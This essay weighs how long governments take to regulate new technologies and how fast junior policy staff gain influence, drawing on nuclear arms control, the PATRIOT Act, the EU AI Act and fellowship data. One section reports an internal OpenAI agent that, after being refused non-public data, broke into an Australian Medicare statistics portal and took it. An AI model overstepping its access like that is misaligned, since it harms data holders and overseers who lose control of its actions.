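Inside knowledge of an agency is worth paying for only if the agency still has important choices to make once a junior has gained that knowledge. Governments have taken from six weeks to 25 years to agree on rules for a new technology or danger. An average across so wide a range would not be useful, so a funder who wants to estimate D, the number of years the window stays open after arrival, has to ask why some decisions were quick and others slow.

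### Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1970

Nuclear weapons are the obvious comparison, because governments had to make rules for them while competing to build them.

| Date | Event | Years after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 0 |
| December 1946 | The Baruch Plan for international control fails to win Soviet support | 1.4 |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb | 4.1 |
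| July 1957 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) comes into being | 12.0 |
| July 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | 22.9 |
| March 1970 | The treaty enters into force | 24.6 |
| May 1995 | Its members extend it indefinitely | 49.8 |

The first proposal was also the most ambitious. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations' atomic energy commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous atomic activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. In December the commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it could not work without Soviet consent.

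The window for that choice lasted 16 months, or four years if a deal remained possible until the Soviet test. A deal may never have been possible. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and it is hard to see what offer would have made him stop.

Which choices were decisive depends on the outcome being considered, but for the arms race between the superpowers they were made early. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the American programme under civilian control and stopped officials from sharing its secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Britain then built its own bomb. In January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Someone who started a first job in August 1945 would have had less than five years' experience by then.

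The important choices about how many countries would have nuclear weapons came much later. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan a reason not to build their own bombs, and of the nine countries that have them, three never joined the treaty and North Korea left it. But the treaty gave governments a common rule and a way to check on each other. Those checks relied on the IAEA, which had modest powers in 1957 and was mainly supposed to spread civilian nuclear technology. Without the agency, the negotiators of the 1960s would have had to set up an inspectorate as well as agree on a treaty.

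For most of the 23 years it took to reach the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a deal was still possible but the main governments weren't ready to make one. Ireland raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958, but a dispute over whether West Germany might share control of NATO's nuclear weapons delayed it. The United States put forward a draft treaty in August 1965, ten months after China's first nuclear test, and the treaty opened for signature less than three years later.

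Some of the people who used that time were very junior at the start. George Bunn was 20 and training as an engineer when the war ended. He became a lawyer, worked for the US Atomic Energy Commission, and helped draft the 1961 law that created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. As the agency's first general counsel, he helped negotiate the treaty. Herbert York was 23 in August 1945 and working on uranium separation for the Manhattan Project. By 1952 he was running the new weapons laboratory at Livermore, and by the end of 1958 he was in charge of research and engineering at the Pentagon.

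The careers of Bunn and York show that someone junior in 1945 could have a role in decisions made decades later. They don't show how often this happened, because both men are known for having succeeded. Some of their seniors were also still working. William Foster, who led the American side in the treaty talks, was 48 and running a steel products company in 1945, and he was 71 when the treaty opened for signature in 1968. A funder in 1945 who wanted someone in place for 1968 could have hired either Foster or Bunn, since both worked on the talks.

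Decisions about other technologies came sooner. Biologists first moved genes between organisms with the modern technique in 1973, and the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines for such work three years later, in 1976. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them thirteen years later, in 1987.

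### Laws passed within weeks of a crisis

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the American government's powers of surveillance, on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (Wong, 2005) describes how Congress rushed it through with hardly any hearings and little real debate. But proposals for many of the powers had already been drafted.

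The Senate had passed a forerunner, the Combating Terrorism Act, on 13 September, after about half an hour of debate on a text that senators had received only half an hour earlier. According to Wong, nearly half of its provisions had passed the Senate a year and a half before. Earlier commissions on terrorism had recommended most of them, and law enforcement officials had been asking for them for years. Wong's figure is for this bill, not the PATRIOT Act, but the Act drew on the same stock of earlier proposals. The Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Litigation* (2016) quotes the journalist Charlie Savage, who wrote that the Act contained powers the Justice Department "had long coveted."

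A pen register records the numbers that someone dials but not what they say, so police can get permission to use one more easily than permission for a wiretap. Officials wanted to extend this rule to the internet even before the September 11 attacks. In April 2000 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, analysed a Senate bill to amend the pen register law (CDT 2000). That July the American Civil Liberties Union testified to Congress on the Clinton administration's proposals for electronic surveillance (ACLU 2000). When the idea came back after the attacks, Peter Swire, who had worked on it under Clinton, supported new legislation but thought the text needed more study. In Brookings' *Administration Wiretap Proposal Hits the Right Issues But Goes Too Far*, he asked Congress to make any measures it passed in a hurry expire after two years.

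Congress partly agreed, and set several of the new powers to expire at the end of 2005 (Swire, *The System of Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Law*). But the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* lists section 216, the pen register change for criminal investigations, among the parts of the Act that Congress made permanent.

The staff were in place too. The Los Angeles Times' *Planned Sequel to Patriot Act Losing Audience* calls Viet Dinh, a Justice Department official, the "driving intellectual force" behind the Act. Dinh was 33, eight years out of law school, and had been in the job since May. On the other side of the negotiations, Senator Patrick Leahy relied on Beryl Howell, who had been on his committee's staff since 1993. Both had some experience, but not the decades that people often associate with a senior hire.

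The expiry dates gave Congress a second chance to consider the Act, which it renewed on 9 March 2006 after a long and bitter argument. *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society* criticizes the administration for insisting on keeping its powers while giving almost none of the details needed to judge them. A junior staffer who joined a congressional committee in the autumn of 2001 would have had over four years' experience by the time of the renewal, but that might not have helped her much without those details.

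gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, generalises from this and two other American laws. The post argues that proposals already written, and people whom officials already trust, almost entirely determine what goes into crisis legislation. That is too strong, and one of the examples is partly wrong. The post traces the bank rescue of October 2008 to a three-page Treasury proposal from months before the crisis. Treasury officials did write a contingency plan that April, but it ran to ten pages, and the three-page bill dates from September, when the crisis was at its worst. Congress then made it much longer.

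The other example is more convincing. In December 2020, hackers were found to have broken into American agencies through software made by SolarWinds. Congress took 15 months to require operators of critical infrastructure to report such attacks, and drew heavily on a commission's report published nine months before the discovery. The law still left the details to an agency, which missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

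If an AI disaster produced a law in six weeks, the people with influence would be those who had spent the previous years writing drafts and getting to know the right committee's staff. A junior with three or four years' experience could well be among them, because a minister in a hurry needs a usable text more than a distinguished author. A crisis therefore shortens the training a junior needs as well as the time available to influence the law. The gabsherm post also notes that all three laws came out of relationships inside government, which is a reason to place a junior there.

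### The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2028

Ordinary laws take years, even when nobody is trying to stop them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU's official journal published the final text on 12 July 2024. The Act will take full effect on 2 August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal, according to the timetable in the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

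The long negotiation had the advantage of leaving time to add rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on them, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway between the proposal and the final text. The member states and the Parliament added a chapter, which has applied since August 2025. People who joined the process late could therefore influence the part of the law that bears most directly on advanced AI.

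Most of the delays came after the politicians had finished. Companies can show that a high-risk system is legal by following official technical standards, so in May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them. The bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then a second one that August. They published the first standard in October 2026 and are still writing the rest. By that October, the Commission had not asked for standards for general-purpose models.

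Without standards in place, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Rules for stand-alone systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for systems inside products such as toys and lifts will apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The postponement was quick. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the Council of the European Union adopted it on 29 June 2026 (*Voting result*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

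The Centre for Future Generations had expected the Act to be hard to amend. The amendment took eight months, which is not long for a change that needed the agreement of the Parliament and the member states. It also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. But most of it made compliance easier for the companies the Act covers, and a stricter amendment would probably have met more resistance. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels only bought itself time.

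A junior who started work on the EU AI Act the day it was proposed would have had three years' experience when the text was final, five when the EU postponed part of it and seven when it took full effect. A specialist with five years' experience can do much of the late work, such as drafting standards and deciding what counts as compliance.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

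In June 2026 the Australian government had to deal with something an AI system had done, whereas all these other governments were dealing with something people had done. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. News of the breach then travelled slowly:

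- OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review that covered billions of agent runs.
- OpenAI told the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, another 29 days later, by emailing an address for tips from the public.
- The agency's staff first looked at the email a day and a half after it arrived.
- The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email.

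Ministers announced their response on 10 November, two months after the email, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). They plan a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one suggesting a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm.

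Two months is fast, but the government was already calling for tighter rules before the breach became known, and was preparing AI laws for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reports that by 6 October the government was consulting on mandatory standards covering the safety of the most advanced models and the power and water that data centres use. The breach seems to have made the plans tougher and more specific, much as the 2001 attacks did for proposals that American officials already had.

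So far the consequences have been mostly political. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October. At the start of December the government still expected to introduce its AI safety law in 2027, so any new duty on OpenAI will take effect at least six months after the breach, and perhaps well over a year after it.

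Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, said of the people who would have to test the models and investigate incidents, "Where are those people in the plan?" If the regulator opens in 2027 or 2028, it will need experienced investigators immediately. Junior staff can also be among its first hires and help decide how the agency works.

### Decades or months

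The time left for governance decisions after the technology arrives also depends on how fast AI changes the world, and forecasts of that speed differ widely.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic and social effects of AI will take decades. They distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption, which is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the full benefit took about 40 years because they had to redesign the building and the work inside it. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm, Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further.

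If they are right, D is measured in decades and any junior hired in 2027 will be ready in time. There might not even be a clear arrival date to count from. Most of the important choices would be ordinary ones, such as what evidence a hospital needs before it trusts a diagnosis, and few would require someone who could change a president's mind. Regulators would make these choices one industry at a time and revise them later.

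But their evidence is mostly about customers. A company that uses AI to speed up its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals to reorganise. No customer had yet adopted the agent that broke into the Australian government's portal, since OpenAI was still using it internally. Slow adoption may delay most of AI's benefits and many of its harms without delaying the harms that come from the laboratories.

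The opposite view starts from how fast AI could improve inside the companies that build it. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how fast AI would progress once it had fully automated AI research, if the progress came from better software alone. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. They acknowledge that these are guesses based on a simple model. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published the same year, goes from an AI that codes better than any human to superintelligence in nine months. It is a story about one possible future, so the nine months is an illustration of their view, not a measurement.

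On this view, D is about one year, perhaps a few, if the window closes when superintelligence arrives. If D is one year and training takes eight, a junior who starts in January 2027 has about a 24% chance of being ready in time under Kokotajlo's November forecast, only slightly more than the 21% chance she would have if D were zero.

The two views predict slightly different things. Superintelligence could exist in a company's data centre for years before most hospitals or courts worked differently. There would then be a short window for controlling it and a long one for deciding how people may use it, a difference that a single value of D does not capture.

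### How far the nuclear comparison carries over

Governments had more than 20 years to limit the number of nuclear powers, partly because bomb fuel is hard to make. Every country after the first still needed large plants, rare skills and several years. The need for chips and electricity could slow the spread of advanced AI in a similar way. But a finished AI model is a set of files, which a thief can copy far faster than anyone can build a uranium plant, and anyone with the necessary chips can then run the copy.

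Nuclear weapons technology also changed less after the first few years. A specialist who understood the hydrogen bomb in the mid-1950s could use most of that knowledge in the treaty talks of the 1960s. Someone who learns to test the AI systems of 2027 may have to relearn the skill several times before 2035. Their knowledge of institutions and people would last longer, unless AI changes those as well.

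AI may speed up decisions too. It could draft technical standards faster, which would have removed one of the main reasons for the EU's postponement, and it could search records of agents' behaviour sooner than OpenAI did. It might also help inspectors verify a treaty. But it would do less to shorten delays caused by people's interests. OpenAI waited 29 days to tell the Australians about a breach it had already documented. Baruch's plan failed because neither side would give up its advantage first, which a better draft would not have changed.

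Suppose AI makes events run ten times as fast, which is roughly what MacAskill and Moorhouse expect of technological progress, but lets diplomats work only twice as fast. The 23 years from Hiroshima to the treaty would shrink to about two years and four months, and the three years of serious negotiation would take up 18 months of that. That would leave ten months for everything that filled the other 20 years, including the failed first attempt, the creation of an inspection agency and the wait for leaders to take an interest.

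Nuclear governance also took several rounds of negotiation. Governments that failed in 1946 could try something smaller in 1957 and something larger in 1968, because no country was strong enough to impose a final settlement. With AI, governments may not get another attempt if one company or country gets far ahead.

The comparison therefore supports a long window more strongly for some choices than for others. Rules for technology that many people already have, such as safety standards, liability for harm and the duties of a regulator, tend to take years to write and come up for revision afterwards. A D of eight years or more is reasonable for these rules, and a junior hired now will probably be in time. For choices about who may build the most powerful systems, and under whose control, the better precedent is the four years before the Soviet test, when technology moved more slowly. If D for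 those choices is between zero and four years, the junior will probably be too late under Kokotajlo's November forecast. A funder who cares mainly about those choices should want somebody who can act sooner.

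## How fast junior staff gain influence, and how many stay

People who argue about junior staff use "ready" to mean three different things. A junior is ready for *useful work* when a supervisor can use the memo she writes. She is ready for *independent work* when her employer can send her alone to a meeting about a technical standard and rely on what she agrees to. She has *authority* when she decides what goes into a draft law, or when the minister who decides consults her first.

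| What she can do | Rough time after her first job starts | What changes it most |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work | Under a year | How much she studied beforehand |
| Independent work | 3 to 5 years | Whether someone experienced has time to supervise her |
| Authority | 8 to 12 years in government | Where she works, since some posts give it much sooner |

The training times of three and eight years in the earlier calculations roughly match the early end of the last two rows. The last row is the least certain because its evidence is mostly individual careers.

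### Useful work in the first year

Asya Bergal, of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, claimed that many newcomers do useful work within a year. She wrote *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* and replied to readers as abergal. She thought that AI arriving early counted somewhat against programmes for school pupils, but another commenter replied that some pupils start doing useful work just as quickly.

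Bergal has watched many careers as a funder, but in her published examples, the time people took to gain influence depends heavily on when you start counting. Marius Hobbhahn began doing AI safety research on the side in 2022, joined the MATS fellowship early in 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. That took about a year from when he began the research, but about eight years from his first week at university in 2015, when someone gave him a book on superintelligence. He then studied machine learning up to PhD level to prepare for AI safety work.

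Catherine Brewer, whose route was closer to governance, went from a student group at Oxford through two fellowships, the second at GovAI, and applied to Coefficient Giving on graduating. Bergal says she partly cherry-picked these stories, so they show that a fast start is possible but not how common it is.

Newcomers to Congress can also be useful quickly. TechCongress places people with technical skills in congressional offices as fellows, and its *Our Impact* lists what some of them did there. They helped to organise the Senate hearing with Sam Altman of OpenAI, helped to draft a House report on technology monopolies, and managed an investigation into the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's allegations. Some fellows have already worked in technology for years, so they are new to policy but not junior, and fellows who help to organise a hearing do not usually decide its purpose.

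The 2023 survey by Bergal's team covers far more people than her examples. Without being given suggested answers, 60% of the 329 respondents named something the team was funding among their four main career influences. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and effective altruism conferences with 12%.

The 60% figure is about what influenced the respondents, so it is weak evidence of whether they went on to influence policy. The sample also leaves out people who attended the same programmes and then went elsewhere. If 100 students join a university group, ten of them end up in the field and all ten name the group, the survey records ten successes and leaves out the other 90 students. Some respondents were not yet working in the field. Most of the effects date from 2020 to 2022, and no governance fellowship appears in the published list of common answers,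 which includes answers given by as few as five people.

### Independent work depends on supervisors

A junior needs someone experienced to correct her before she can move from useful work to independent work, and MATS confirmed in 23 interviews in late 2025 that such people are scarce. A bad hire would use up supervision that organisations can't spare, so they identify candidates who need little supervision mainly by having worked with them or through a recommendation from someone they trust. A junior without such a recommendation may therefore never get a job where she could earn one.

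Fellowships are supposed to solve this problem, but interviewees said that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can do well without close supervision. Many fellows do more than one fellowship. Christopher Clay went through more than 600 profiles of current and former fellows at nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including GovAI's, and found that over 10% had done another fellowship afterwards. At ERA and the Talos Network, two of the nine, close to a third had done another before or afterwards. A second fellowship can be good training, as it was for Brewer, but it delays the first proper job.

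Much of the knowledge needed for governance posts comes only from working in or near government, so MATS' interviewees preferred placements in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks to policy papers that fellows write on their own. They also wanted people who could tolerate frustrating procedures and accept partial wins. Most of the interviews concerned technical research, including the comments about AI reducing the demand for junior staff. MATS calls the result a synthesis of impressions, so it doesn't estimate how many years junior staff take to gain influence.

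The Horizon Fellowship, which places people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Washington policy jobs, does set a threshold for government placements. According to the call for applications in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' full-time work and no PhD, can go only to think tanks. People with at least three years' relevant experience, or a PhD, can also go to Congress and federal agencies. Even there, the host organisation directs and supervises all their work.

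A junior who starts her first job in January 2027 will have three years' experience in January 2030. If Horizon keeps its present calendar, she could apply that August and start at a federal agency in the summer of 2031, about four and a half years into her career. She might get in a year earlier if Horizon is flexible about its three-year threshold. Horizon is only one route, and congressional offices hire some people straight from university. But Horizon's threshold is close to the three years and three months it takes to finish a first full contract on GovAI's ladder, and both fit an estimate of three to five years.

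### Authority over decisions

In 2026 Horizon added a level for people who typically have at least 12 years' experience. It expects to place them in jobs such as leading a programme of work or advising senior decision-makers. Some people reach jobs like these sooner. Herbert York was running a nuclear weapons laboratory seven years after Hiroshima, and Viet Dinh worked on the PATRIOT Act eight years after law school. Both men are well known because they rose so fast, so a successful junior might hope to get there in eight years, but the average is probably longer.

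Congressional staff often gain authority by delegation, because members can't follow every subject. An adviser who knows one subject well may in practice decide a senator's position on a technical clause. These advisers are often young. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) describes Connor Sandagata, who went from a fellowship to a job as policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, covering AI, export controls and permits for data centres. An earlier fellow worked in Congress at the height of the pandemic and later became a director of AI policy and strategy in a federal under secretary's office. She had left that post by 2025, according to TechCongress, so she reached it within about five years of her fellowship.

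The quickest way to make large decisions may be to work for a funder. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Some junior candidates can get these jobs. Max Nadeau, who makes grants there for technical research, had a job offer by the time he graduated. But a grantmaker only has authority over money, and can't make a government adopt a rule that she paid a think tank to draft.

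The arms control field has trained junior staff for decades, and some have reached high office. The Scoville Fellowship's *Post Fellowship Careers* lists a former fellow who is now an assistant deputy administrator at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and another who advises the White House budget office on industrial strategy. The fellowship chose which former fellows to list, so the list can't show what share reached such positions or how long it took.

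### How many are still there after eight years

Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy or government after their fellowship. This figure covers their next job, not where they worked several years later. Horizon began only in 2022, so it can't yet have followed any of them for eight years.

TechCongress is older, and its retention rate depends heavily on what counts as staying. By December 2025 it had placed 130 fellows, of whom 35, or 27%, had at some point become full-time congressional staff. A funder who wants people in Congress would call that a modest success. One who wants public-spirited technologists would be pleased that about two-thirds of alumni went into the public sector or work with a social purpose. Neither figure shows how many still work on AI.

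Comparing fellows with people who nearly became fellows is a better test of whether an early placement changes a career. Sciepura, Wall and Linos, in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, did this for 2,141 applicants to four American public service fellowships. The comparison group was applicants who reached the last stage of selection but got no offer or no placement, according to a policy brief on the same research (The People Lab, *Getting your foot in the door*, 2025). The researchers compared how the two groups' careers changed after they applied, which removes any difference between them that stayed constant over time.

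In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap then shrank but lasted for at least eight years from the start of the fellowship, according to The People Lab's project summary, *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* More of the finalists worked at universities, consultancies, law firms and private companies, so the gap does not simply reflect a difference in employment.

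So a first placement seems to have a lasting effect on where people work. But the gap between fellows and finalists doesn't measure how many fellows stayed. If 50% of fellows and 35% of finalists worked in government in the eighth year (invented figures), the fellowship would have added 15 points, but half the fellows would still be outside government. The programmes also had nothing to do with AI; one was for people working in child welfare.

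Technologists may be harder to keep. FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* describes a study of fellowships that brought technologists into the American government for a year or two. One explanation it gives for fellows leaving is that the programmes were advertised as a "tour of duty", so people may have treated them as a career break. About 20% of fellows became government suppliers within two years, and they may still have had some influence in that role.

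Routes into government can close. The Trump administration has since abolished one of the four programmes that Sciepura and colleagues studied, the Presidential Management Fellowship, which recruited people with advanced degrees into federal agencies. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Linos discusses how losing such programmes might make it harder to build a good public workforce.

### What retention and growth do to her position

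These figures don't give a yearly exit rate for AI governance, so we have to assume one. If 10% of a cohort leaves the field each year, about 43% (0.9⁸) remains after eight years.

| Share leaving each year | Still in the field after 3 years | Still in the field after 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 66% |
| 10% | 73% | 43% |
| 20% | 51% | 17% |

To have three people with eight years' experience in January 2035, a funder would have to hire seven juniors in January 2027 if 10% leave each year, or 18 if 20% leave. The earlier estimate of a junior's value assumed that 60% stay for eight years, which means only about 6% leave each year. If 10% leave each year, a junior's value on Ord's forecast falls from 0.68 to 0.54.

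People probably don't leave at a steady rate, since many find out in the first year or two that they dislike the work or can't get a permanent job. Suppose 20% of the remaining staff leave in each of the first two years and 5% in each year after that. Then 47% are left after eight years, close to the 43% left if 10% leave every year. But someone who has stayed for two years has a 74% chance of reaching eight. A funder who wants experienced staff in 2035 might therefore get more for the money by helping people in their third year to stay than by paying for extra beginners.

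Junior staff who stay soon become relatively senior if the field grows fast. A field of 1,000 people, including this year's recruits, that grows by 25% a year and loses nobody will have 1,000 × 1.25⁸, or about 5,960, people after eight years. About 4,960 of them, or 83%, will have arrived after this year's recruits. At 10% growth, the field will have about 2,140 people, and 53% of them will be newer. Departures increase these shares. If 10% of people leave each year, whatever their experience, and the field still grows at the same net rates, a recruit who stays will have been there longer than 93% of her colleagues at 25% growth and 80% at 10% growth.

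Something like this has already happened in AI safety, which grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. By 2025, anyone who had stayed since 2017 had been in the field longer than about 95% of the people in it.

People with more experience than most in a new field can get management jobs and invitations to advise officials much earlier than they would in a field like diplomacy. That experience doesn't give them authority inside a ministry, where many colleagues may have served for 20 years. The calculation also counts a trade negotiator who joins the field in 2034 as a beginner, although she may well be the one ministers listen to.

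### What a hiring freeze would do

If most funders decided in 2027 that AI was too close for juniors to be worth hiring, the field would have a gap in its workforce some years later. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, a paper for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, model how a hiring freeze of this kind affects companies. In their model, the freeze comes from AI making staff more productive. It works as follows:

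1. A company has a fixed number of tasks. A senior can do more of them than a junior.
2. In each period some juniors learn enough to become seniors, and some people at both levels leave.
3. AI makes staff more productive, seniors especially. The seniors the company already has can now do nearly everything, so it hires hardly any juniors.
4. By the next period many of those seniors have left and there are few juniors to promote. The company is short of seniors, so it hires a large number of juniors to get the work done.
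5. When those juniors are promoted there may be too many seniors, and the company cuts junior hiring again, though by less.

In one of the paper's simulations, the company has 100 tasks. In each period 41% of seniors and half of juniors leave, and a junior has a 79% chance of learning enough for promotion. AI raises a senior's output from 1.4 tasks to 2.42 and a junior's from 1 to 1.02. Working through those numbers gives the following workforce:

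| Period | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 |
| 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 |
| 4 | 28 | 31 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 |

Friebel and colleagues call the people who look for a first job in period 1 a "lost cohort". Only one job is open to them, down from 43, so nearly all of them miss the chance to learn. The next cohort has 40 jobs to apply for and few seniors above it.

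If AI changes productivity alone, the ratio of juniors to seniors eventually returns to where it started, because it depends only on how fast people learn and leave. Let *d*ₛ and *d*ⱼ be the shares of seniors and juniors who leave in each period, and *q* the chance that a junior learns enough for promotion. The number of seniors is stable when:

juniors ÷ seniors = *d*ₛ ÷ (*q* × (1 − *d*ⱼ))

With the simulation's numbers, that is 0.41 ÷ (0.79 × 0.5), or about 1.04.

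In another version of the model, seniors promoted from within know things about the company that outsiders don't. The company then promotes only its own people, and its value falls whenever it runs short of them. It still doesn't hire extra juniors ahead of the shortage, because a spare junior's future value is less than her current wage. So a shortage of experienced staff in 2035 would not prove that funders had been wrong to stop hiring juniors in 2027.

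In the model, every senior was once a junior in the same labour market, but an AI governance think tank can hire a diplomat or a competition lawyer who has never had a junior job in AI policy. A freeze in 2027 would leave it short of people who had worked in AI policy for eight years, but it could still find people with judgement and contacts. A nonprofit's workload also isn't fixed in advance, so it may do less when it lacks staff.

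The model's delay does apply to AI policy, since nobody can gain eight years' experience in the field in one year. Recovery could also be harder than in the model. In its basic version, a company short of seniors hires 40 juniors, who get on with the tasks, but a think tank short of seniors would have nobody to supervise them.

The same reasoning about flows gives a rough estimate of how many experienced outsiders a growing field needs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI governance has 100 seniors and wants 125 next year. Each year 10% of seniors leave, 20% of juniors leave, and one in eight of the juniors who stay learns enough for a senior post. The field needs 35 new seniors, 10 to replace those who leave and 25 to grow. Each junior has a 0.8 × 0.125 = 10% chance of becoming one of them, so the field would need 350 juniors to fill all 35 posts without hiring outsiders.

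If each senior can supervise only two juniors, the field has room for 200 juniors, who supply 20 of the 35 new seniors it needs. The other 15 have to come from outside. If the field had stopped hiring juniors some years earlier and had none left to promote, all 35 would have to come from outside.

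## Whether human policy staff still count once AI can do their work

Planning for 35 new seniors a year only makes sense if the field will still need seniors. By 2035, AI may write better policy memos than anyone in the field. A junior hired in 2027 could by then have learned everything her employer hoped she would, but have skills that no minister needs.

### Learning more slowly than AI improves

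In a 2026 online discussion about recruiting people into AI safety, one commenter guessed that perhaps half of those who start serious work in the next year will always lag behind the best AI systems in research ability, because AI will improve faster than they do. The commenter, who expects AI to beat top human experts in 2028, would already spend less on the earliest stages of the pipeline into the field.

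This could happen long before AI outperforms the field's best people. Supervisors train beginners partly because beginners' work is useful to them. If an AI agent does that work better, a supervisor gains little by giving it to a newcomer, and the newcomer loses the training that came with it. Not every newcomer could manage AI agents instead. The commenter expected that another agent would soon do that job as well as a person who knows little about AI safety.

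In November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without any human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. Few juniors improve that much in seven months. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers changed what they delegated, so part of the gain may come from choosing suitable tasks. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement, though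 one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over them in ideas.

The replies to the commenter were mostly about how people in AI safety can be useful. One participant thought that very little of their impact comes from research, and that more comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI and from using AI to help governments and companies coordinate. Another said that newcomers don't need five years of research experience to contribute, especially since they can use the same AI models to improve. The commenter agreed about the five years and conceded that the original argument applies much less to policy and communication work.

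That concession is reasonable for someone whose job is to persuade a legislator, but less convincing for the many governance jobs that consist largely of research, such as comparing draft laws or working out what a company's safety tests found. Junior staff in those jobs compete with AI much as junior scientists do.

### How well AI does legal and policy work

Legal work is closer to policy work than AI research is, and AI is still unreliable at the harder parts of it. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the best model fully passed about a quarter of the tasks in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark in October, up from about 7% in May. These are long tasks with several steps. On Legal Research Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can research and answer questions of American law, the top score rose from 48% in July to 55%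 in October. Zhang, Esposito and Yang all work for a company that makes legal benchmarks, but it made neither of these two.

Practising lawyers write the questions in Legal Research Bench, and each answer has to meet about nine requirements on average. An answer that misses one scores zero because, as *Thomson* (2026) explains, a partly correct legal answer can look sound while leaving out something critical. If the requirements were independent and equally hard, a 55% pass rate on nine-part questions would mean that the AI met about 94% of the requirements (0.94⁹ ≈ 0.57). A draft that good could save a lot of time for a lawyer able to spot the missing point, but a beginner often couldn't spot it.

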